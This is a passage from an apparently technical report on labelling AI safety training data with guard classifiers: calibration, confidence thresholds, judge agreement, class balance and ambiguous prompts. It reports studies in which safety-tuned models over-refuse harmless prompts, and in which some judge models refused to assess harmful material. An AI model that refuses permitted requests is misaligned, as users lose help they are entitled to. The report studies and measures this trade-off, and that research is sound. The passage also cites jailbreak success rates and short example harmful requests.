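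Measurements of the same guard model's calibration can differ widely. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 15.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, and Pham and colleagues report 6.3%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the figures are 28.8% and 4.5%. The difference may come from how they treated Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. Lek and colleagues used the strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and Pham and colleagues may have counted it as safe. If so, the guard's calibration depends partly on whose policy is used to assign the true labels.

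Calibration can also fail when the format of the text changes. Pham and colleagues found that this small Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 2.1% to 9.3% on ordinary prompts and responses. Its ECE rose to between 39.5% and 49.2% on three unfamiliar benchmarks, which contained records of AI agents using tools and cases that it had to judge by a policy supplied with the input. All six public guards they measured had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these three benchmarks. Good calibration on a published benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be well calibrated on a new pool. A classifier can also be well calibrated on a pool as a whole but not on particular groups within it.

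### What recalibration changes

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant T before the softmax. The developer usually chooses T to minimise NLL on a labelled sample. For two labels, the probability becomes

p(harmful) = σ( (z₁ − z₀) / T )

A temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which counteracts overconfidence. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91.

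With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the labels or the order of the examples by score, because dividing every logit difference by the same positive number preserves the signs and order of those differences. It does change which examples a given threshold keeps. With T = 2, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the examples that scored at least 0.988 before scaling, so the developer could have selected the same ones by raising the original threshold to 0.988. With three or more labels, this equivalence is no longer exact, because the top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels.

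So temperature scaling can't fix a classifier that gives its wrong labels higher scores than its right ones. By the same reasoning, a classifier that ranks well may still be usable even if it is poorly calibrated. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples from the pool can measure accuracy above several cutoffs and choose one, much as Mu and colleagues fitted their cutoffs to 518 responses. For that developer, Qwen3Guard's strong ranking may matter more than its ECE.

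Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard a blank input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. To correct for it, the method divides each label's probability on a real example by its probability on the blank input. This moves the cutoff for "unsafe" from 50% to the probability of "unsafe" that the guard assigns to the blank input. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard assigned a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of "safe", so after the correction it would label as unsafe anything with more than a 0.5% probability of "unsafe".

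This probably explains why the method helped WildGuard on some benchmarks and hurt it on others. On the two sets that contained only harmful prompts, its ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

| Average ECE before and after, from Liu and colleagues | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
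|---|---|---|
| Prompts (6 guards) | Fell for 4, by 0.3 to 2.2 points | Fell for 5, by 0.2 to 2.9 points; WildGuard rose from 14.4% to 24.1% |
| Responses (9 guards) | Fell for 8, by 0.5 to 3.3 points; MD-Judge rose from 11.4% to 14.5% | Fell for 2; rose for 7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses, though the gains are small in both cases. They chose each temperature on a single benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others, which is a hard test of temperature scaling. In a further experiment, choosing the temperature on 100 examples similar to the test data worked better. On jailbreak prompts, contextual calibration lowered ECE for five of six guards, by as much as 24.6 points for Llama Guard 2. The exception was Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which tends to answer "unsafe" on a blank prompt, so the correction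 made it less likely to label attacks unsafe.

A related method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the guard's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled examples. It could be convenient for a developer with a large unlabelled pool, but it works badly if the pool is mostly safe or mostly harmful. On HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%, presumably because it treated a correct tendency to answer "unsafe" as bias.

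Pham and colleagues report larger gains on a newer guard. Its average ECE on the three unfamiliar benchmarks was 30.0% without correction, 18.5% with temperature scaling, 15.3% with contextual calibration and 7.9% with their own method, which penalises overconfidence during training. These differences may not be due entirely to the calibration methods. On one benchmark, F1 was 66.8% for the uncorrected guard and 64.7% for the temperature-scaled one. Temperature scaling cannot change F1 by itself, so the two versions must have differed in some other way.

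### Agreement between judges as a substitute

When no usable confidence score is available, agreement among several judges can replace it, as in the Qwen Team's vote. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct if the judges tend to make mistakes on the same examples.

Suppose three judges each label 90% of prompts correctly and their errors are independent. They agree on 73% of prompts, and only 0.14% of their unanimous labels are wrong. Now suppose all three mislabel the same 5% of prompts, and their errors on the rest are independent. Each judge is still right 90% of the time, but 5.8% of the unanimous labels are wrong, about forty times as many. The judges also agree more often, on 86% of prompts, which a developer could easily take as a sign that the labels are more accurate.

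Guards trained on the same data can make the same errors. Lek and colleagues trained their guard on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, two public safety datasets. Pham and colleagues started from an existing Qwen3Guard model and drew training cases from Aegis 2.0, the WildGuard data and two other public sets. If the people who labelled Aegis 2.0 tended to mark fiction about suicide as harmful, both guards could learn to do the same, and a vote between them would count that tendency twice.

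Judges can also rely on the same misleading cues. Lek and colleagues showed four guard models a request about credit card details, revealing it a little at a time. In the guards that predict a verdict word, the phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the result, and the score for "unsafe" could become very high even when the rest of the request made it harmless. Three such guards could therefore agree on the wrong label with high confidence.

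The closest direct evidence comes from outside safety. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models label semantic relations between words in a sentence. About half the labels were wrong, and three models tended to confuse the same categories. This suggests that the errors were not random, though it does not show that the models mislabelled the same sentences.

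Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested judges much more broadly. They combined 37 language models with five styles of instruction and compared the verdicts with one person's labels on 534 items. Six of the eight datasets concerned unwanted output such as harmful advice, malicious code and successful jailbreaks. They dropped models that couldn't keep to the required format, scored poorly or ran too slowly, and ended with 12 models and three styles of instruction. The best judge, GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step, reached an F1 of 0.96.

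The 12 remaining models then judged every item five times, with random sampling turned off. The lowest agreement between runs was 95.54%. Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was more accurate. A developer therefore learns little about which labels are wrong from rerunning a judge, at least under these settings, because a judge that mislabels an item once will usually mislabel it again.

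Asking a judge to review its own verdict didn't help either. Biskupski and Kleber showed six models their own first answers and asked them to correct any errors, and the results got worse for nearly every combination of model and instructions. F1 fell by 0.01 for GPT-4o and by more for small models.

Some judges did not always give a verdict. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to assess harmful material, and content filters blocked so many requests to OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini that the researchers had to exclude those three models. A vote that requires every judge to answer would therefore lose harmful examples before any confidence threshold was applied.

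Biskupski and Kleber did not measure whether different judges fail on the same items, and their judges were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025. A developer can check a panel for shared errors with a modest human-labelled sample. If three judges are each right 90% of the time but all agree on well over 73% of the sample, their errors overlap, and the share of unanimous labels that people reject shows how unreliable unanimity is as a result.

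## How a threshold changes the balance of harmful and harmless examples

Even a well-calibrated classifier can be confident much more often about harmless prompts than about harmful ones. A single threshold then removes a larger fraction of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones. In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, this reduced the harmful share from 20% to 15%.

Suppose a share s of the pool is truly harmful. Let c₁ be the coverage of the truly harmful examples, i.e. the share of them that pass the threshold with either label, and let c₀ be the coverage of the truly harmless ones. The harmful share of the kept set is

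s′ = s·c₁ / ( s·c₁ + (1 − s)·c₀ )

The numerator counts the harmful examples that pass, and the denominator counts everything that passes. Filtering multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless examples by c₁/c₀. A stricter threshold that halves both coverages therefore leaves the mix unchanged, while one that halves only c₁ also halves the ratio.

The formula works for any two groups, such as examples from two source datasets. The filter used to build PiKacHHU kept 16.0% of the candidate pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 8.0% of those from HH-RLHF, so PKU-SafeRLHF's share rose from 47% of the candidates to 64% of the final dataset.

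### A pool of 100,000 prompts

In this invented example, a pool of 100,000 prompts contains 10,000 harmful ones, and the threshold is 0.9. The classifier confidently labels 40% of the harmful prompts as harmful and 2% as harmless. It confidently labels 80% of the harmless prompts as harmless and 0.3% as harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, labelled harmful | 4,000 | 270 | 4,270 |
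| Kept, labelled harmless | 200 | 72,000 | 72,200 |
| Discarded | 5,800 | 17,730 | 23,530 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The threshold keeps 42% of harmful prompts and 80.3% of harmless ones. Of the 76,470 prompts kept, 4,200 are truly harmful, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 5.5%. In the discarded set, the harmful share is 24.6%, which makes that set a good place to sample for more harmful examples.

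Overall, 470 of the 76,470 kept labels are wrong, or 0.61%. But the error rate is 6.3% for "harmful" labels (270 of 4,270), compared with 0.28% for "harmless" ones. The overall rate is low because 94% of the kept labels are "harmless". If the developer pairs every "harmful" prompt with a refusal, about one refusal in sixteen will teach the model to refuse something it should answer.

The kept set has about 17 "harmless" labels for every "harmful" one, and a developer might want equal numbers. Randomly cutting the harmless class to 4,270 examples leaves about 12 wrong labels in it. With the 270 wrong labels in the harmful class, that makes 282 out of 8,540, or 3.3%. This is more than five times the overall error rate before balancing, even though no label has changed. An audit done before balancing would not reveal the increase unless it reported the error rate for each class.

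The problem gets worse as harmful prompts become rarer. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts were harmful and the classifier labelled each class at the same rates as before. It would then confidently label 400 harmful prompts and 297 harmless ones as harmful, so 43% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. The overall error rate would be 0.40%, lower than in the original pool.

A developer sees only the classifier's labels, so they need hand-labelled examples to estimate the coverages. A random sample of 500 prompts from the original pool would contain only about 50 harmful ones. An estimate of 42% coverage based on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

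### How a stricter threshold can tilt the balance

Unequal coverage can arise even when the two classes are equally common. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, a paper on image classification, show this with a simple model. Each example is a single number, and each class follows a normal distribution around its own mean. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two means and becomes more confident with distance from it. If one class is more spread out than the other, the share of labels that go to the more spread-out class depends on the threshold τ:

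P(wide) = ½ Φ( (d − L) / σ_w ) + ½ Φ( (−d − L) / σ_n ), with L = log( τ / (1 − τ) ) / β

P(wide) is the probability that an example receives a confident label for the wide class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. d is the distance from each mean to the boundary, and L is the distance from the boundary at which confidence reaches the threshold. The constant β sets how quickly confidence grows, and σ_w and σ_n are the spreads of the wide and narrow classes. The first term covers correct labels, and the second covers examples of the narrow class that the classifier mislabels. Swapping σ_w and σ_n gives the probability for the narrow class.

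Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger threshold makes the labels more imbalanced, which is true at the high thresholds developers tend to use but not at every threshold. With d = 1, β = 2 and spreads of 1 and 0.5, the wide class gets 43% of the labels with no threshold, 51% at a threshold of 0.9, 64% at 0.95 and 95% at 0.99. At 0.99, hardly any examples of the narrow class are far enough from the boundary to meet the threshold.

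A developer can't tell from the model which class a threshold will favour in safety data, and so has to measure it. The threshold could discard a larger share of harmful prompts than harmless ones, because many harmful prompts resemble ordinary questions. But a classifier trained mostly on blatant attacks might instead be most confident about harmful prompts.

### Separate thresholds and quotas

The simplest way to restore the original mix is to drop harmless examples at random. In the invented pool, keeping 38,430 of the "harmless" labels makes the "harmful" ones 10% of the total. The error rate rises slightly, to about 0.9%. This method adds no doubtful labels, but it throws away 33,770 labels that are almost all correct and doesn't recover the 5,800 harmful prompts that the threshold removed.

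Setting a separate threshold for each class can bring back some of the harmful examples that a single threshold removes. Amini and colleagues describe an early form of self-training that used one threshold for the positive class and another for the negative class. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for "harmful" to 0.7, and this admits another 2,100 prompts, of which 1,500 are truly harmful. The harmful share of the kept set rises from 5.5% to 7.3%, but the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong rises from 6.3% to 13.7%.

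A developer can set thresholds this way without knowing the true class shares, by using a hand-labelled sample to choose a cutoff for each class, as with a single threshold. The developer needs the true shares only if the thresholds are meant to reproduce them.

A quota fixes the number of labels for each class and lets the threshold fall wherever it must. He, Yang and Qi (2021), in *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, used quotas to label every pixel in street scenes, where a single threshold had favoured common classes. Their quota for class j is

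n_j = α · N · r_j

where N is the number of items in the pool, α is the fraction of them to label, and r_j is the share of class j in a hand-labelled set. The method then takes the n_j most confident predictions for that class.

To keep 76,470 prompts with a harmful share of 10%, the invented pool would need 7,647 "harmful" labels. Only 4,270 pass the threshold, so the other 3,377 would have to come from lower-confidence predictions. If a third of those were wrong, the error rate among all 7,647 "harmful" labels would be 18%. The quota sets the number of "harmful" labels but doesn't limit how many of them are wrong.

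A quota also assumes that the hand-labelled set has the same class shares as the pool. He and colleagues justify this by random sampling, but safety researchers often build their labelled sets to be roughly balanced. For example, nearly half of the 518 responses that Mu and colleagues labelled were to prompts that called for a refusal. Applying an even split to the invented pool would require 38,235 "harmful" labels, but the pool has only 10,000 harmful prompts, so at least 28,235 of those labels would be wrong.

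Some earlier segmentation methods avoided this assumption by keeping the same percentage of each class's predictions. As He and colleagues point out, this carries over any bias in the predictions. If a classifier labels too few prompts harmful, the selected data will still contain too few harmful examples.

Overconfidence also makes it harder to set a threshold. In the street scenes, 81.3% of road pixels had a confidence of exactly 1, so no cutoff could select the right number, and He and colleagues dropped the surplus at random. Guard models that give most prompts a score close to 1 could also require random dropping.

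### Adaptive thresholds

In image classification, the threshold can also change during training. Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2022), in *Barely-Supervised Learning*, found that when only a few images per class had labels, a high threshold left most images unused, while a lower one led to confirmation bias. Changing the threshold is meant to avoid both problems, and their method includes thresholds that adapt to help under-represented classes.

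Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, set a threshold for each class from the number of predictions that are already confident. If σ(c) is the number of predictions for class c above a fixed threshold τ, the basic rule is

threshold for c = τ · σ(c) / max σ

The class with the most confident predictions keeps the full threshold, and the others get lower ones. The rule relies on the classes being about equally common, so that a low count of confident predictions means the class is hard to learn. In a pool with few harmful prompts, the count for "harmful" is low mainly because such prompts are rare. In the invented pool, the threshold for "harmful" would be 0.9 × 4,270 / 72,200, or about 0.05. With two labels, the predicted label's confidence is never below 0.5, so every "harmful" prediction would pass.

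Wang and colleagues' method, FreeMatch, has a similar weakness. It sets the threshold for each class by multiplying the model's average confidence on unlabelled data by the average probability the model gives that class, then dividing by the highest such average. Suppose the average confidence in the invented pool is 0.93, and the average probabilities are 0.10 for "harmful" and 0.90 for "harmless". The threshold for "harmful" is then 0.93 × 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.10, which again excludes nothing. At that average confidence, the threshold excludes nothing whenever the average probability of "harmful" is below about 0.35.

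Published error rates on images fit this reasoning. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for models trained with 40 labelled images. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of ten kinds of object. SVHN has photographs of house numbers, and some digits are more common than others.

| Rule | Error on CIFAR-10 (balanced) | Error on SVHN (unbalanced) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold (FixMatch) | 7.47% | 3.81% |
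| FlexMatch | 4.97% | 8.19% |
| FreeMatch | 4.90% | 1.97% |
| Fixed quota (CBST) | 16.65% | Not reported |

FlexMatch did better than the fixed threshold on the balanced images but worse on the unbalanced ones. Its developers think the thresholds for rare digits stayed low even after the model had learned to recognise those digits, which let in wrong labels. Results for SVHN varied a lot between runs, but FlexMatch was also worse there with 1,000 labelled images. FreeMatch did well on SVHN, but only after its developers restricted its thresholds to between 0.90 and 0.95, so the adaptive rule could change them very little.

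The quota's poor result may not apply to safety labelling. Wang and colleagues suggest that CBST performed poorly because it selected examples at a preset rate throughout training, while the right rate changes as the model improves. A developer who labels a pool once, with a finished classifier, doesn't have this problem, but also misses the main benefit of adaptive thresholds, which comes from using more data as the classifier learns.

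Developers of safety data for text often set the class ratio directly. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for instance, uses two harmless examples for every harmful one in all of its safety training sets. Developers can fix a ratio without estimating the true class shares, because they are choosing what to train the model on.

### What the mix does to the trained model

Training on too few harmful examples risks harmful compliance, and training on too many risks over-refusal. Mu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied the ratio of harmful to harmless examples. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal in two Llama models that had already had safety tuning.

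They sampled 64 responses from the model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and had three guard models vote on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts that got both harmful and safe responses, and trained the model on the hardest half of these, paired with its own safe responses. A second version alternated the same examples with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, paired with helpful responses.

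| Model and training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Harmful and harmless, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
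| Harmful and harmless, 1:1 | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

Adding the harmless prompts let through two or three more attacks in every hundred and removed a large part of the over-refusal, though by no means all of it. The mixed sets were also twice as large, so both the size and the ratio changed. But when Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts instead of harmful ones, its refusals of ordinary prompts barely changed, which suggests that training itself did not cause the over-refusal. As in Mu and colleagues' experiments, the models that helped select the data also scored the results.

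Adding more harmful examples can cause over-refusal just by diluting the rest of the training data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports this for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Its developers added refusal examples but no general data, so the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, although they measured it on only 34 prompts.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares about 22,000 general-purpose examples from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless ones built around phrases taken from the harmful training prompts. The 248 led to much less over-refusal. Filtering by confidence could remove examples like these, because a classifier is probably least sure about harmless prompts that contain such phrases. In the invented pool, the 17,730 discarded harmless prompts may be more useful against over-refusal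 than most of the 72,000 that remain.

A model seems to need fairly few harmful examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which training data with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) recommends a separate ratio to general data for each of three types of harmful data, and together these ratios come to between 5 and 8 safety examples per 100 general ones. By either standard, the drop from 10% to 5.5% in the invented pool need not make the model comply with harmful requests, provided the remaining harmful prompts cover the full range of requests it should refuse.

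*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) goes further and advises against mixing in any general data. In its experiments, attacks succeeded more often when general preference data replaced any proportion of the safety data. But this comparison measured only attack success. Gupta and colleagues also found that mixing reduced safety somewhat, but their models over-refused without mixing, so following the paper's advice would risk the same problem.

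The same share of safety data can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the dataset it comes from. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-tuned models on tasks such as mathematics and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. For Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 20.2% with no safety data. It fell to 7.5% when they drew the safety examples at random from the public dataset Aegis, and rose to 59.2% when they drew them from BeaverTails. They attribute the rise to noisy examples. BeaverTails includes responses that annotators marked unsafe, so a random draw may well have included some answers that comply with harmful requests.

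The same experiments included a quota within the harmful class. WildGuard picked out refusals of harmful requests, Qwen3Guard sorted them by type of harm, and the researchers sampled evenly from each type. With BeaverTails, the attack success rate was 27.9%, much lower than with a random draw but still higher than with no added safety data. The improvement over the random draw can't all be attributed to even sampling, because the random draw had skipped the WildGuard step. When the researchers varied the share of safety data for the mathematics task, fewer successful attacks generally came with more over-refusal. However, adding more BeaverTails examples made the model less safe.

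The wording of the training responses to harmful prompts can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is a problem, and on both together. The models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests at every safety dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. A developer who needs to keep a large share of harmful prompts may therefore be able to reduce over-refusal by rewriting the responses.

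## What happens to ambiguous cases and to minority language

Restoring the proportion of harmful prompts after filtering doesn't bring back the prompts the filter removed. Within each class, a confidence threshold favours examples that look typical to the classifier. It tends to drop requests close to the line between harmful and harmless, and ordinary requests in a dialect the classifier handles badly.

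### What a confidence filter removes

The invented pairs below show the kinds of request most at risk.

| Kind of request | The model should answer | The model should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | Which cleaning products should I never mix? | Which cleaning products should I mix to hurt my flatmate? |
| Fiction | Write a scene in which police arrest a poisoner | Write a scene in which a poisoner recites a working recipe |
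| Medicine | How much of this heart drug is dangerous? | How much of this heart drug would kill my aunt unnoticed? |
| Security | How do I check my own router for weak passwords? | How do I get into my neighbour's router? |
| Quoted abuse | A boy called my son a "worthless rat". How do I report it? | Write a message telling my classmate he is a worthless rat |
| Alarming words | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I kill my neighbour's python? |

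The two prompts in each pair share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but differ in what the user wants or in how much usable detail the answer would contain. A classifier that relies partly on vocabulary will often be unsure about both.

These pairs matter because blatant examples fit too many rules. If a training set contains only requests like the bomb prompt and the cake prompt, a model could get all of them right by refusing requests that involve dangerous substances, contain an alarming word, or would help someone do harm. Training on that set doesn't favor the rule about harm over the other two. Training on the cleaning-product pair does, because a model that refuses by topic will get one of the two prompts wrong.

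Some developers write such examples deliberately. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on harmless prompts that are close to harmful ones in topic and wording. The harmless prompts about hacking cover authorised testing, vulnerability disclosure and defensive malware analysis, and those about chemical weapons cover treaties, laboratory safety and decontamination. The developers also wrote harmless prompts that mirror individual harmful ones, and these pairs contributed most of the boundary data. They reason that a generic safe prompt can't teach a model why a sensitive topic is sometimes allowed.

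Classifiers also mislabel some prompts that are far from harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, reports occasional false alarms on prompts about family gatherings and romantic interest.

### Whether to drop them

One reason to drop ambiguous examples is that their labels are the least reliable in the dataset. A wrong label on the cleaning-product question teaches the model to refuse safety advice, which may be worse than having no example at all.

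Some examples also have no agreed answer. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team describes how it found examples for its "controversial" label. It split its training data in half and used each half to train a strict model and a loose one, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. The models trained on one half then labelled the other, and the team marked an example controversial if the strict and loose labels conflicted. (The report first says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then assigns them to the strict model, so one of the two statements must be a slip.)

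How a classifier treats these cases strongly affects its scores on public benchmarks. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe rather than safe raises the F1 of the largest Qwen3Guard from 76.0% to 91.4% on the Aegis benchmark, but lowers it from 81.3% to 68.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Whichever way a developer labels such prompts, the labels will conflict with one group of annotators.

The case for keeping ambiguous examples is that users will send such requests anyway. A model that wasn't trained on the cleaning-product pair must still respond to both prompts, and it will extrapolate from the examples it was trained on. If the policy gives a clear answer, a developer who discards the example loses a chance to teach that answer. There are also options between keeping and discarding. Kumar and colleagues trained on PiKacHHU's easier pairs before its harder ones, and a developer can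 send uncertain examples to experts.

Data from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) can show, for offensive language, whether the examples that are hard for a classifier to label are the same ones people disagree about. The researchers had five classifiers vote on English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. They then chose similar numbers of tweets from each level of agreement and had five people vote on each tweet. The percentages below come from their table of votes.

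| Classifiers' vote | Tweets | All five people agreed | People split three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,022 | 53% | 21% |
| Four to one | 3,360 | 36% | 32% |
| Three to two | 3,371 | 35% | 34% |

About a third of the tweets that the classifiers disagreed on most were perfectly clear to people. A filter that kept only unanimous predictions would discard these tweets along with the ambiguous ones.

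A filter on classifier agreement would also let most of the ambiguous tweets through. In the full pool, the classifiers voted unanimously on 92% of tweets. People would split three to two on about 8% of the tweets unanimously voted "not offensive", and on a much larger share of those unanimously voted "offensive". Even if the rate were only 8% for both groups, together they would contain more than twice as many three-to-two splits as the rest of the pool. Such a filter is therefore a poor way to remove ambiguous cases, at least with these classifiers, which were all versions of the same early language model, BERT.

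Leonardelli and colleagues also tested whether ambiguous tweets are useful for training. Each training set had equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets, labelled by majority vote.

| Training tweets | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| People split four to one | 900 | 0.734 |
| People split three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
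| Unanimous and three to two | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| All three kinds | 2,700 | 0.745 |

Training on the most divisive tweets worked better than guessing, which would score about 0.5. But adding them to the clear tweets made the classifier slightly worse, even though it doubled the training data. Mildly ambiguous tweets were nearly as useful as clear ones. Leonardelli and colleagues argue against discarding hard cases, because the disagreements they read seemed to come from real differences in interpretation. Many of the tweets were rhetorical questions, expressions of anger at nobody in particular, or replies to a message the annotators couldn't see. These differences are a good reason to record the disagreement, but the scores give little support for training on a three-to-two majority as if it were the truth.

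The evidence favours keeping examples that are hard only for the classifier, provided someone checks their labels. Examples whose labels people disagree about are not much use until someone makes a policy decision about them.

### Hard prompts against random ones

The closest experiment in safety tuning comes from Gupta and colleagues, who also compared their hardest jailbreak prompts with random ones. They measured a prompt's hardness as the share of the model's 64 responses to it that at least two of three guard models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) labelled harmful.

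Llama 3 8B gave both safe and harmful responses to 2,388 of the 5,000 prompts, and these formed the pool. Another 2,607 prompts were left out because they drew no harmful responses, so there was no failure to learn from, and 5 because they drew no safe response to use as a training target. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B had a pool of 2,488 prompts.

One version of the training set contained the hardest half of the pool and another contained a random half. Each prompt kept the same safe response as its target in every version, so the versions differed only in their prompts. For the 8B model, even the hardest half included prompts that had produced only about 6 harmful responses in 64.

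The table adds results for the random versions to those for the hard ones. The mixed sets alternate the harmful prompts with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks.

| Model and training data | Successful attacks | Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, harmful only, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, harmful only, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
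| 8B, mixed, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B, mixed, random half | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B, harmful only, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, harmful only, random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B, mixed, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B, mixed, random half | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

In the mixed sets, choosing the hardest prompts stopped about 3 more of every 100 attacks, or 35% of the remaining successful attacks on the 8B model and 50% on the 3B model. It also made the models refuse 14 to 19 more of every 100 harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A second benchmark of such prompts showed similar increases of 11 points for the 8B model and 18 for the 3B model. On ordinary harmless prompts, the differences were small and went in opposite directions.

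Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on only the hardest prompts makes a model more likely to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, while the easier prompts in the random half teach it to make finer distinctions. They say the effect appears only in the mixed sets, but the 8B model trained on harmful prompts alone shows a smaller difference in the same direction, 83.8% against 78.6%.

In this experiment, a prompt's hardness depends on the model being trained, and a hard prompt isn't necessarily ambiguous. All 5,000 prompts came from a collection already labelled harmful. A chatbot can comply with a request for bomb instructions inside an elaborate role-play even though a guard model would confidently label the request harmful, and a confidence threshold would then keep it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which clearly harmful prompts to train on than about what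 a developer loses by discarding doubtful ones.

Judging errors may also have affected the easy end of the pool. Of the 1,194 easiest prompts for the 8B model, 39% had exactly one response out of 64 judged harmful, and one mistaken vote by the guards would be enough to put such a prompt in the pool.

The selection of the harmless prompts bears more directly on ambiguity. The researchers sampled four responses to each prompt and dropped it if the model refused every time, because that left no helpful response to train on. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time. If refusals had been spread evenly, this rule would have dropped about 0.1% of the prompts, but it dropped about 9%. The model must have been refusing some harmless prompts almost every time, and helpful answers to those prompts would have been the most useful training data. A stronger model could have written the missing answers. Gupta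 and colleagues propose this for the harmful prompts that always succeeded, but not for the harmless ones.

They tested only Llama models, and they chose the halfway cutoff after looking at how hardness was distributed. The trade-off still appears in both models, and it gives developers a reason to keep easier harmful prompts as well as hard ones.

### Selecting for low confidence

Cai, Li and Dong (2025), in *Low-Confidence Gold*, reversed the usual threshold and kept examples on which a classifier's confidence was below 0.7. They grouped the instructions in Alpaca, a general dataset of 52,000 instructions and responses, by similarity. They then trained a small classifier on the 3% of examples nearest the centres of the groups to predict which group an instruction belonged to. They stopped its training early so that it would learn only the broad outlines of each group. Finally, they applied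 it to the remaining examples and selected about 6,000 of those it was least confident about.

Models trained on this selection scored higher on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of 10, than models trained on 6,000 random examples or on the whole dataset.

| Model | All 52,000 examples | 6,000 random examples | 6,000 low-confidence examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.02 | 4.31 | 4.89 |
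| Llama 3 8B | 3.72 | 3.91 | 4.96 |

Even 1,000 low-confidence examples scored 4.87 on Mistral and 4.78 on Llama. The paper's other benchmark results are less dependable because the random selection has the same four scores and average for both models, which looks like a copying error.

Cai and colleagues' result supports the idea that unusual examples can be more useful than typical ones when their responses are sound. It does not show that safety developers should also select for low confidence. The classifier was unsure which topic group an instruction belonged to, and nobody used its answer as a label. Each instruction already had a response, which stayed the same whatever group the classifier chose. In safety tuning, the label decides whether the response is a refusal or an answer, so a doubtful label means a doubtful response. Cai and colleagues also ran no safety tests.

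### How a threshold can widen gaps between groups

A filter can make the kept labels more accurate overall but less accurate for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold, which is the same rule developers use to keep labels.

Their explanation uses a quantity called the margin. They first convert the probability p of the predicted label to a confidence of ½ log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1.1 when p is 0.9. The margin equals this confidence if the prediction is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin. With a threshold τ, the classifier keeps correct predictions with margins of at least τ and wrong ones with margins of −τ or less. The accuracy of what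 it keeps is

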